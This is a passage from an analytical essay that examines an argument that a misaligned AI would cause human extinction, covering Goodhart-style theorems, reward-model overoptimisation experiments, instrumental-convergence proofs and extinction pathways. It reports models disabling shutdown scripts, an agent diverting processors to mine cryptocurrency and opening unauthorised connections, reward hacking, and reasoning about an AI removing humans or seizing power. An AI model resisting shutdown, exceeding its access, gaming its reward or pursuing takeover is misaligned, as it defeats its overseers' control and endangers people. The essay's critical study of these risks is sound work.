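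Marklund and colleagues think the truth is nearer the second case. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of future requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. But picking out an acceptable outcome, rather than a particular one, may take very few bits. If one record in a hundred is acceptable, it takes log₂ 100, or fewer than 7 bits. The bound is prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. This could well be true of all the ways to arrange matter, since hardly any of them contain living people, but it is an assumption about the world and does not follow from the theorem.

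### What the bound assumes

The first theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learned that people hate a blackout in Ohio could infer nothing about how they feel about one in Texas. Marklund and colleagues accept that this is a limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes form known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula is the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

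They argue that the multiplier 1/p could still be in the millions, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all unattainable together. This is plausible for small groups, such as records that differ by a few characters, but much less plausible for broad ones. Suppose the most attainable group consists of all outcomes in which the lights stay on, nobody is hurt and people still run the grid, and that a capable system could achieve this in nine environments out of ten. With a baseline of 0.01, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.6. The theorem leaves open whether a system can learn to group outcomes as broadly as people do, and correctly, including in cases that nobody has met.

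Both theorems also assume that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Human values developed among things people could get, so the two are probably connected. A designer who knew about the connection could concentrate on the outcomes most likely to matter.

The result depends even more on the assumption that the designer fixes the goal in advance. In the case with a million groups, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need only 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Even where naming an acceptable outcome takes a terabyte, the total would fall from half a million terabytes to half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues recommend research into goals that a system keeps updating as it learns from people. Such goals would help only if the system accepted the updates.

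The bound is also a minimum, so a goal could contain far more than the required information and still be unsafe. "Catastrophic" here means that average true utility falls below the threshold, which can happen without anyone dying. The same paper shows that a system with suitably limited capabilities can be better than having no system, even when its goal carries very little information.

### Noise, outliers and worse

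The models so far concern how well a goal matches human values across all possible states. Other researchers study only the highest-scoring options. Let V be an option's true utility and X the proxy's error, so the proxy score is V + X. As a system accepts only options with higher and higher scores, V can behave in quite different ways.

| What happens to true utility | A case in which it happens |
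|---|---|
| It keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score | V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution |
| It returns to the average for options nobody selected | V and X are independent, and very large errors are much more common than very large values of V |
| It falls to its lowest possible value | The largest errors occur where V is lowest |

The top row shows regressional failure, in which the system partly selects for noise. If V and X are equally spread out around zero, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. People who expected 10 will be disappointed, but they still gain from every increase in the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case.

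Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when the middle row applies. It requires a heavy-tailed error, which means that for every t > 0

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

If the error X is heavy-tailed, the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about selecting high scores needs a slightly stricter condition, that when two independent errors have a huge sum, it is nearly always because one of them is huge. The true value V must also have a finite average and a lighter tail than X, so that x^q × P(V > x)/P(X > x) goes to zero as x grows, for some q above 1. Under these conditions, as the score required for selection rises, the average of V among the selected options returns to its average among all options. They call this "catastrophic", although it means only that optimisation brings no gain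 in average true value.

Suppose the true utility V follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. Then one option in a thousand has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a true utility above 10. Nearly every option that scores above 10 therefore has a large error and an ordinary true utility. Similarly, if a clerk occasionally adds a zero to an exam mark, the top of the class list will be average pupils whose marks have an extra zero.

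Heavy tails also defeat the common safeguard of penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. With the same 1/x³ tail, a model could add at least 10 to its average score by producing an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers. Its divergence would be about 0.0003. Choosing the better of two answers each time gives a divergence of 0.19, more than six hundred times as much.

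Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as people would. They scored tens of thousands of texts and searched for others with unusually high scores. The results mostly fitted light tails. The best text they found was so improbable that a model giving it one time in a hundred would reach a divergence of about 13, but would raise its average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, although a better search might have found more worrying texts.

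Light tails guarantee a good result only if the error is also independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. No distribution in the example has a heavy tail, and the errors average zero at every level of true utility, but almost all the highest scores go to middling options that the proxy happened to overrate.

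An error with a heavier tail can do less damage than one with a lighter tail. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where the true value is small, and the probability of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x^(b−1), so a larger b means a lighter tail. The average true value of options that score above m is then about 1/m^(b−1). At m = 10, this is 0.01 if b is 3 but only 0.0001 if b is 5.

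Maier and colleagues take this research to support the much stronger conclusion that a harmful outcome is a plausible default under strong optimisation, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. They also argue that developers should accept a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can find the breaking point in advance. But the theorems cover only particular distributions, so they do not establish what the default is.

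### Measured curves

Researchers can measure the point at which optimising an imperfect goal stops helping if they use a model in place of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the large model's score changed.

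They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and larger proxies did better. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

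The formulas give two of the thresholds that a quantitative version of Goodhart's law would need, the point where the true score peaks and the point where it returns to its starting value. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the second threshold is at twice that distance. If the true score peaked at the best of 100 answers, for example, the whole gain would be gone at the best of about five million. For reinforcement learning, the second threshold is e (about 2.7) times as far away as the first. The decline is gradual, so anyone who could see the true score would have plenty of time to stop. The worst result in these experiments is a bad answer, so the curves do not show where a threshold for extinction would be.

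Independent errors with light tails cannot produce this fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true utility, so the answers a proxy overrates most also tend to be bad.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

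*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much more optimisation a proxy can take when it learns from more data. The stand-in for human judgement had 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and were tested by using them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for the logarithm without the square root and 57.1 percent for growth in proportion to the number of comparisons.

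Either way, the gain grows very slowly. In their theoretical model, it is at most proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Doubling a gain limited by data would mean raising M, the number of comparisons, to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. The model also implies that developers should let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. Like Marklund and colleagues' model, it treats the values of different answers as independent. Its good fit suggests that this approximation is usable for choosing among answers to a prompt, which is a very different task from choosing among futures for the world.

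A proxy that agrees more often with human judgement is not always safer to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the models trained with them reached a lower peak rating. Those models' ratings also fell further after the peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run the rating fell from 803 to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, the final version would win about 15 percent of comparisons with the best one.

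The size of the system being trained also mattered, with larger writers peaking earlier. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the two smallest writers peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. A writer with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and one with 8 billion at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that larger models peaked at almost the same divergence as smaller ones. The two results are hard to compare because one is in training steps and the other in divergence, but the newer one fits the worry that more capable systems find the faults in a proxy sooner.

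In all these experiments, the measure treated as the truth is itself a proxy. Raychev and colleagues used a model that had learned from votes on Reddit and agreed with them 79 percent of the time. In one setting where this model rated the quick judge's writer higher, 94 percent of that writer's stories at its measured peak began with the same line. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the quick judges' writers in 42, which is close to chance. A developer who stopped training at the measured peak might therefore have already passed the point where human readers would have wanted to stop.

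## Why a wrong goal gives reasons to disrupt the environment

The experiments on reward models involved only text, but the second premise is about systems that act in the world, where a faulty goal could do far more damage. The premise is that such a goal gives a system instrumental incentives to disrupt its environment, because the system can modify almost anything there or take it apart for resources. Similarly, a road builder levels a field without any hostility towards the beetles in it, because the road has to go there and the plans don't take beetles into account.

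The premise is only that a system has an incentive to disrupt its environment. Kovarik and colleagues include the condition "in the absence of additional constraints", so the system could have a stronger reason not to. They also require that any model used to test the premise let the system modify or dismantle virtually everything around it. The online conference venue Gather Town is useless as a model by this standard, because its many parts are inert.

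### Chess robots and paperclips

*Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. A later version, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), explains how a chess-playing robot would acquire a drive for resources. The robot would need computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so a goal that mentions only chess would give it a reason even to rob banks.

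The reasoning has four steps:

1. The system could achieve its goal more fully, or more certainly, with more matter, energy, computing power or money.
2. It can get these from its surroundings at a lower cost than they are worth to the goal.
3. Nothing else in the goal counts heavily enough against taking them.
4. So the system has an overall reason to take them.

Hardly anyone disputes that resources are useful. Critics mostly attack the claims about cost and about what else the goal contains.

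Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends this reasoning from chess to a wide range of final goals. He lists five things that would help with most of them: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but nearly all have a reason to, since not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of whatever else they want.

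Bostrom gives two reasons to think that a machine without rivals would still seek more resources than it needs to keep itself running, even without the motive of status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. First, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, including backups, defences and faster thinking. Second, getting more of them would take very little effort, because a single self-copying probe could eventually collect resources from much of the observable universe. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant resources to plan better and to defend the planet.

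Bostrom applies this reasoning even to a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Suppose it is 99 percent sure after the first count, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The tenth recount then raises its confidence by about nine trillionths. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the system keeps counting as long as no other action scores higher. If recounting had even a tiny drawback, the system would stop early. Bostrom acknowledges that the example assumes acquiring resources has no relevant drawback for the system. He also says that agents without the right technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that competition between equally powerful agents complicates the analysis in ways nobody fully understands.

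### Resources, power over people and survival

Writers on AI risk often treat using up resources, gaining power over people and avoiding shutdown as a single tendency. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) lists self-preservation, power-seeking and resource acquisition separately, although he calls the last two closely related and notes that "power-seeking" is used as an umbrella term. The distinction matters here because the second premise depends only on the use of resources.

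Neither survival nor power disrupts the environment by itself, though both become important later in the argument, when people try to stop the system. A system that stores a spare copy of itself on a disk has made itself safer without disturbing anything larger than the disk. One that persuades a parliament to pass a law has gained power over people while using hardly any material. A system can also have a reason to disrupt the environment without having a reason to survive. If it has to make as much steel as it can by Friday and then switch itself off, it has a reason to melt down park railings, but no reason to keep running after Friday.

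One person can gain power without anyone else losing it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Material resources are rarely like this, because steel used in a machine can't also be used in a bridge, and a field covered with solar panels can't be used to grow wheat.

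### Stripping a region the system does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a result specifically about resources. It models the universe as a set of regions. A single agent acts in all the regions, and some of its actions produce resources that it can use in other regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the feasible plan that maximises this sum. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally.

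They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it may need resources at first but never leaves the agent with fewer, and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are their example, because making them takes energy that they later return. Suppose a region to which the agent is indifferent contains a cheap lunch. If the resources from it would let the agent get a better result elsewhere than the best it could get without any resources from that region, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

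The proof compares two plans. The first is any plan that takes nothing from the region, and the second takes the cheap lunch and uses the resources elsewhere. The agent is indifferent to the region, so the region adds the same amount to the sum under both plans. The rest of the universe adds at most u under the first plan and more than u under the second, so a plan that takes nothing from the region cannot be optimal.

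The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about what happens in the region. Let Δ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states. Every optimal plan still includes taking the region's resources if doing so raises the value of the rest of the universe by more than Δ. For example, if taking them would raise that value from 100 to 110, the agent takes them when Δ is 5, but the theorem doesn't apply when Δ is 20.

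Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and turns the bit into X permanently. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Take two regions with four bits each. Humans live in region H, which starts as 1010. Region A starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. The agent's best plan depends on how much a 1 in region H is worth to it:

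| Value of a 1 in H | Final state of H | Final state of A | Score | Best score without touching H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 | 6 |

An agent that values region H very little burns all of it for energy. An agent that values it more keeps the 1s but still burns the 0s, and one that values it most replaces the 0s with 1s. The agent changes the region in all three cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that human preferences are unlikely to survive such an agent, whether or not it cares about the region.

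That conclusion depends on how the agent is assumed to care about region H. An agent that assigned five points to the region staying exactly as it was would leave it alone, because burning it could raise the score elsewhere by only two points. The general theorem is also weaker than the toy universe suggests. It guarantees only that the agent will take at least one resource-yielding action in the region, which could be as mild as collecting rainwater or buying timber.

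Some critics of Omohundro had argued that intelligent machines would cooperate with people to gain from trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades while trading yields more than taking by force, so how it treats people depends on how powerful it is. Another critic, Frank Tipler, argued that resources are so plentiful in the universe that machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent could use the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, and would ignore the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded.

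A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores roughly 100 million joules. Burning everything that grows there would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent that planned years ahead would want the land and the sunlight more than the wood, so it would have a reason to clear the land for solar panels.

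Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits of their model. It treats the world as a set of independent regions, unlike real physics, and it places the agent outside the world it acts on and makes it more or less omniscient. They think a less capable system would also strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but their theorems do not cover such systems.

### Counting over a decision tree

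Another formal approach asks what most goals have in common, whatever they are about. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. A simplified version of their main example has one starting point and four states in which the agent can stay for ever:

```
start -- shut down --> Off
      -- go left ----> A
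      -- go right ---> choice of B or C
```

Suppose the rewards for the four final states are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and the agent's best move is always towards the state with the highest one. That state is "Off" in 6 assignments, A (reached by going left) in 6, and B or C (reached by going right) in 12. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, although no assignment gives it a special reason to value survival.

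Turner and colleagues start with any one reward function, rather than picking functions at random, and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. An action "tends to be optimal" if, whichever function one starts with, at least as many rearrangements make it better than the alternative as make it worse. They proved that going right tends to be optimal compared with going left, because the agent's options on the right include a relabelled copy of its options on the left, plus something more.

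In an environment like the one above, this proof showed that at least half of reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They add that a Pac-Man player can reach a huge number of states by staying alive, so perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

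Turner and colleagues also give an exact measure of power. The power of a state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the agent values a reward one step later. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that leads straight to n permanent destinations has a power of n/(n + 1). "Off" has a power of 1/2, and the choice between B and C has a power of 2/3. Extra options soon add very little. A hundredth destination raises the figure by about one ten-thousandth, so an agent with 99 would not give up much for another.

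The result depends on how much the agent cares about later rewards. An agent that cares only about its next step has no reason to prefer the side with more options, because it will never use them. The vote also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

The theorems support the second premise less than people often assume, because they concern survival and open options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers others. One of their examples is evidence against the premise. An agent crossing a room tends not to smash a vase in it, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. Many things in the environment are also easier to destroy than to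 restore, and an agent that wanted to keep its options open would have some reason to spare them.

Turner later criticised this work. In a note added in May 2023 to the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the result correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training. The later paper with Tadepalli no longer assumes that agents act optimally.

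### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney tried to state the thesis without assuming rewards or regions. An agent faces a decision tree with choices, chance events and final outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. Nobody knows its goal, so it counts as randomly drawn. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a goal more or less probable, no goal is excluded in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. A feature of the agent's situation can then be a convergent goal in three strengths:

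| Strength | What a random agent does when one option ranks higher on that feature |
|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose that option as the other |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose that option |
| Absolute | It chooses that option with probability 1 |

How strongly the preference for power converges depends on what "more power" means. If one option allows everything another does and more, preferring it is strictly convergent. For example, a rail pass that covers the same cities as another pass plus Rome is better for travellers who want to see Rome and no worse for anyone else. If an option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, preferring it is absolutely convergent, because the agent can then do a little better whatever its preferences are. Money, energy and computing power may come close to widening possibilities in this way. Tarsney considers the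 link to resources somewhat tenuous, because it assumes that they help with every goal.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that in such cases no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two tools. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If an agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, its expected value is 1 with the first tool and 5/6 with the second. If it values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, the figures are 1/3 and 1/2. Which tool gives an agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

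These difficulties shrink as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best position an agent can be in, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be a poor guide in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything and seeking power is very risky.

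A little algebra shows what such an agent would have to weigh. Let W be the value it assigns to gaining near-absolute power, B the value of the best it can do without trying, and L the value of trying and failing. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than

(B − L)/(W − L).

If W is 100, L is 0 and B is 20, the agent has reason to try if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If it already expects 95 from living peacefully among people, it needs a chance above 95 percent. A system that is almost certain to succeed will try in both cases, and in any other case where success would leave it better off. Defenders of extinction-level Goodhart's law can assume such a system because the law concerns the limit of extreme optimisation, but people predicting how the next few generations of AI will behave cannot make that assumption.

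### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were selected at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that lead to more choices later. He found no tendency to acquire resources or preserve itself, and concluded that the instrumental convergence thesis gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

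Gallow also thinks that some versions of the thesis are true but uninteresting. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results imply that some agents will give something up or take a risk to gain power. These results also cover survival and free information as special cases, at least approximately.

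Wanting to keep its options open does not clearly give an agent reason to harm people, either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Unlike the agents of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Gallow's random agents are almost never indifferent to a region, because an agent with random desires about the whole world has desires about its forests, rivers and people. The smile-maximiser and the chess robot care intensely about one thing and not at all about the rest, so a forest is spare material to them. Someone who expects training to produce narrow goals can therefore accept Gallow's result and still think that an AI would use up the forest.

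Random desires would not protect the environment. If a system ranked a million possible arrangements of the world at random and could bring about any of them, the chance that it would rank the present one first would be one in a million. The system would very probably change the world because it preferred a different arrangement, not because it had an instrumental incentive, such as needing the parts for something else. The conclusion that humans would go extinct might still hold in such a case, but the second premise, as Kovarik and colleagues word it, would not explain the disruption.

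### From useful to worth any price

Thorstad objects that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things, such as money, would help to realise many goals, and that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. A catastrophe also requires that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad compares this with robbing a bank. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over the human race.

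This is an objection to the claim that nothing else in the goal outweighs the reasons for taking resources. A defender can reply that the second premise asserts only an incentive, and that Thorstad has an incentive to rob the bank, but not a sufficient one. This reply saves the premise but makes it less useful, because an incentive that is always outweighed leads to no disruption. The argument for extinction therefore has to show that the incentive would outweigh the scruples.

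The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggests when a system's reluctance to harm people would give way. Let Δ now measure how much the system minds harming a region where people live. If each extra unit of resources is worth one point to its main goal and Δ is 15 points, the system will harm the region once doing so yields a net gain of 16 units. If the gain can grow without limit, a larger Δ only postpones this. But if the main goal can never be worth more than 10 points in total, a Δ of 15 is enough to prevent the harm, however powerful the system becomes. Giving absolute priority to avoiding the harm would also prevent it. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for goals that can be fully satisfied or that put avoiding harm to people first, and weakest for goals that always gain from more material, like the number of smiles.

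Thorstad also raises a technical objection to counting arguments such as Turner and colleagues'. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In one it counts one sheep, in another two sheep, and so on. If Dreamland has 100 such states and replaces "Off" in the tree above, the agent could end up in 103 places, only three of them outside Dreamland. Across all the ways of assigning 103 different rewards to these places, staying out of Dreamland is best in fewer than three percent.

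Defenders of the counting argument can accept that most agents would go off and count sheep, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see no real difference between one sheep and two, which would mean that the number of states is not good evidence about what agents want. The second answer is more plausible. It does not affect the argument about resources, because matter and energy are useful for what a system can build from them, however we count states.

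Thorstad's third objection is that shuffled rewards are a poor guide to real agents. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a valid reward function, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, training does not produce a system's goals by shuffling them. Tarsney accepts this and does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random.

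The counting theorems therefore don't show that a trained system will probably seek power. A defender of the second premise can make a narrower argument by assuming that the goal is already wrong and examining what it leaves out. A goal that omits rivers gives a system no direct reason to spare them. The system may still spare them because they are useful, because using them is not worth the effort, or because the goal includes people who care about rivers. How often any of these reasons would be strong enough depends on which goals training produces.

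Thorstad thinks the errors in those goals will be modest, because language models understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This makes a crude misunderstanding of the goal less likely. But the Anthropic model that attacked a real software project in July 2026 could also often recognise such an attack as harmful when asked.

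### What current models do

Fourie describes the empirical evidence for instrumental goals in AI as limited. Much of it concerns interruption, because researchers can easily test whether a model will let someone switch it off.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 13 models a series of simple tasks on a computer. Partway through, the model learned that the computer would shut down before the tasks were finished. Nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown, but it had enough access to do so. Across more than 100,000 trials, several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some still disabled it in up to 97 percent of trials.

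The models' behaviour varied a great deal with the wording, which suggests that a fixed wish to survive does not explain it. They complied more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was clearer, but less often when it appeared in the system prompt, even though that part of the input normally has more authority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier version of the experiment and proposed a simpler explanation. The model had instructions to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and it could not follow both. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the tasks, the models they tested stopped interfering with the shutdown. Their explanation is that the models had given priority to the wrong instruction, perhaps because training had mostly rewarded finishing tasks.

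Instrumental convergence doesn't require a wish to survive, however. Bostrom's thesis is about agents that avoid shutdown because it would stop them from completing something else, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its tasks fits that description. A model might also disable the script because it treats it as one more obstacle, like a missing file, without representing its own survival at all. The experiment cannot easily separate these explanations, but it does suggest that, in this setting, stating priorities clearly can often remove the behaviour.

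An accident at the Chinese company Alibaba is closer to the second premise because it involved resources. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent being trained to carry out computing tasks, diverted some of the researchers' processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had not been told to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed anything in the training results.

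They interpreted this as an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools by itself. But cryptocurrency has no obvious use for completing a programming task, so it is unclear what goal the mining would have served. The mining could also have come from trial and error, which makes agents try many actions that lead nowhere, or from the many mining instructions in internet text. Because this was an accident, there was no comparison group to separate these explanations. A better test would vary how much extra computing power helps with a task and measure whether the agent takes more when it helps more.

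## Whether disruption would end in human extinction

The third premise is about unlimited disruption, which Kovarik and colleagues argue could lead to extinction in two ways. People might die as a by-product, or the system might kill them pre-emptively because they would object to its plans. More limited disruption need not kill anyone. Diverting a few processors to mine cryptocurrency wouldn't, and covering a desert with solar panels probably wouldn't either.

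### By-product or removal

An AI could kill people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, without any conflict. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) imagines an indifferent system that encloses the Sun to collect its energy and leaves the Earth to freeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that rapid industrial growth would more plausibly ruin the climate first.

Waste heat alone could cause human extinction. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If fusion-powered machines released another 120,000 terawatts of heat, the planet would have to radiate twice as much energy. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature at which the planet radiates would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), from about 255 to 303 kelvin. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level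 in about 13 years.

Extinction from overheating the planet depends mainly on the second premise, that a wrong goal gives a system reasons to disrupt the environment. A system with no reason to keep taking resources would stop long before it heated the planet enough to kill everyone. The first premise matters too, because a system whose goal gave people enough weight would put its machines somewhere else.

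Removal depends more directly on the first premise, because only a system with some human values would use extra resources to restrain its opponents instead of killing them. The second premise explains why people would oppose the system, which is that it is changing things they want to keep. Soares adds another motive for removal, which is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that one could be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Someone in the discussion disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

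The idea that a system would kill people to remove an obstacle is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. If a powerful enough system can get round any restriction, people who object to it are hardly an obstacle, and it gains little by killing them. Christiano argued that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. But even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. A system is therefore most likely to kill people as obstacles while it could still lose, whereas deaths as a by-product are most likely once it has enough industry to change a planet. Because the third premise is about extreme optimisation, it has to rely mostly on people dying as a by-product.

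### Leaving no survivors

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Grouping "all" with "almost all" makes sense for that purpose, but the third premise requires the death of all humans. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

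*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, treats extinction as needing its own argument. It breaks a typical path into steps: something hazardous has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent. Each step needs separate evidence, because people live in many places and circumstances and some may adapt. The analysis gives no probability of extinction.

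If each of the six transitions had an 80 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all six happening would be 26 percent. But a system strong enough to defeat every attempt to stop it would probably also be strong enough to prevent recovery, so the later transitions might be nearly certain once the earlier ones had happened.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, studied the physical difficulty of killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed.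 They looked at three methods:

| Method | What RAND found |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would probably survive even if all 12,000 or so warheads went off. There are too few to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. |
| Engineered diseases | A combination could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. |
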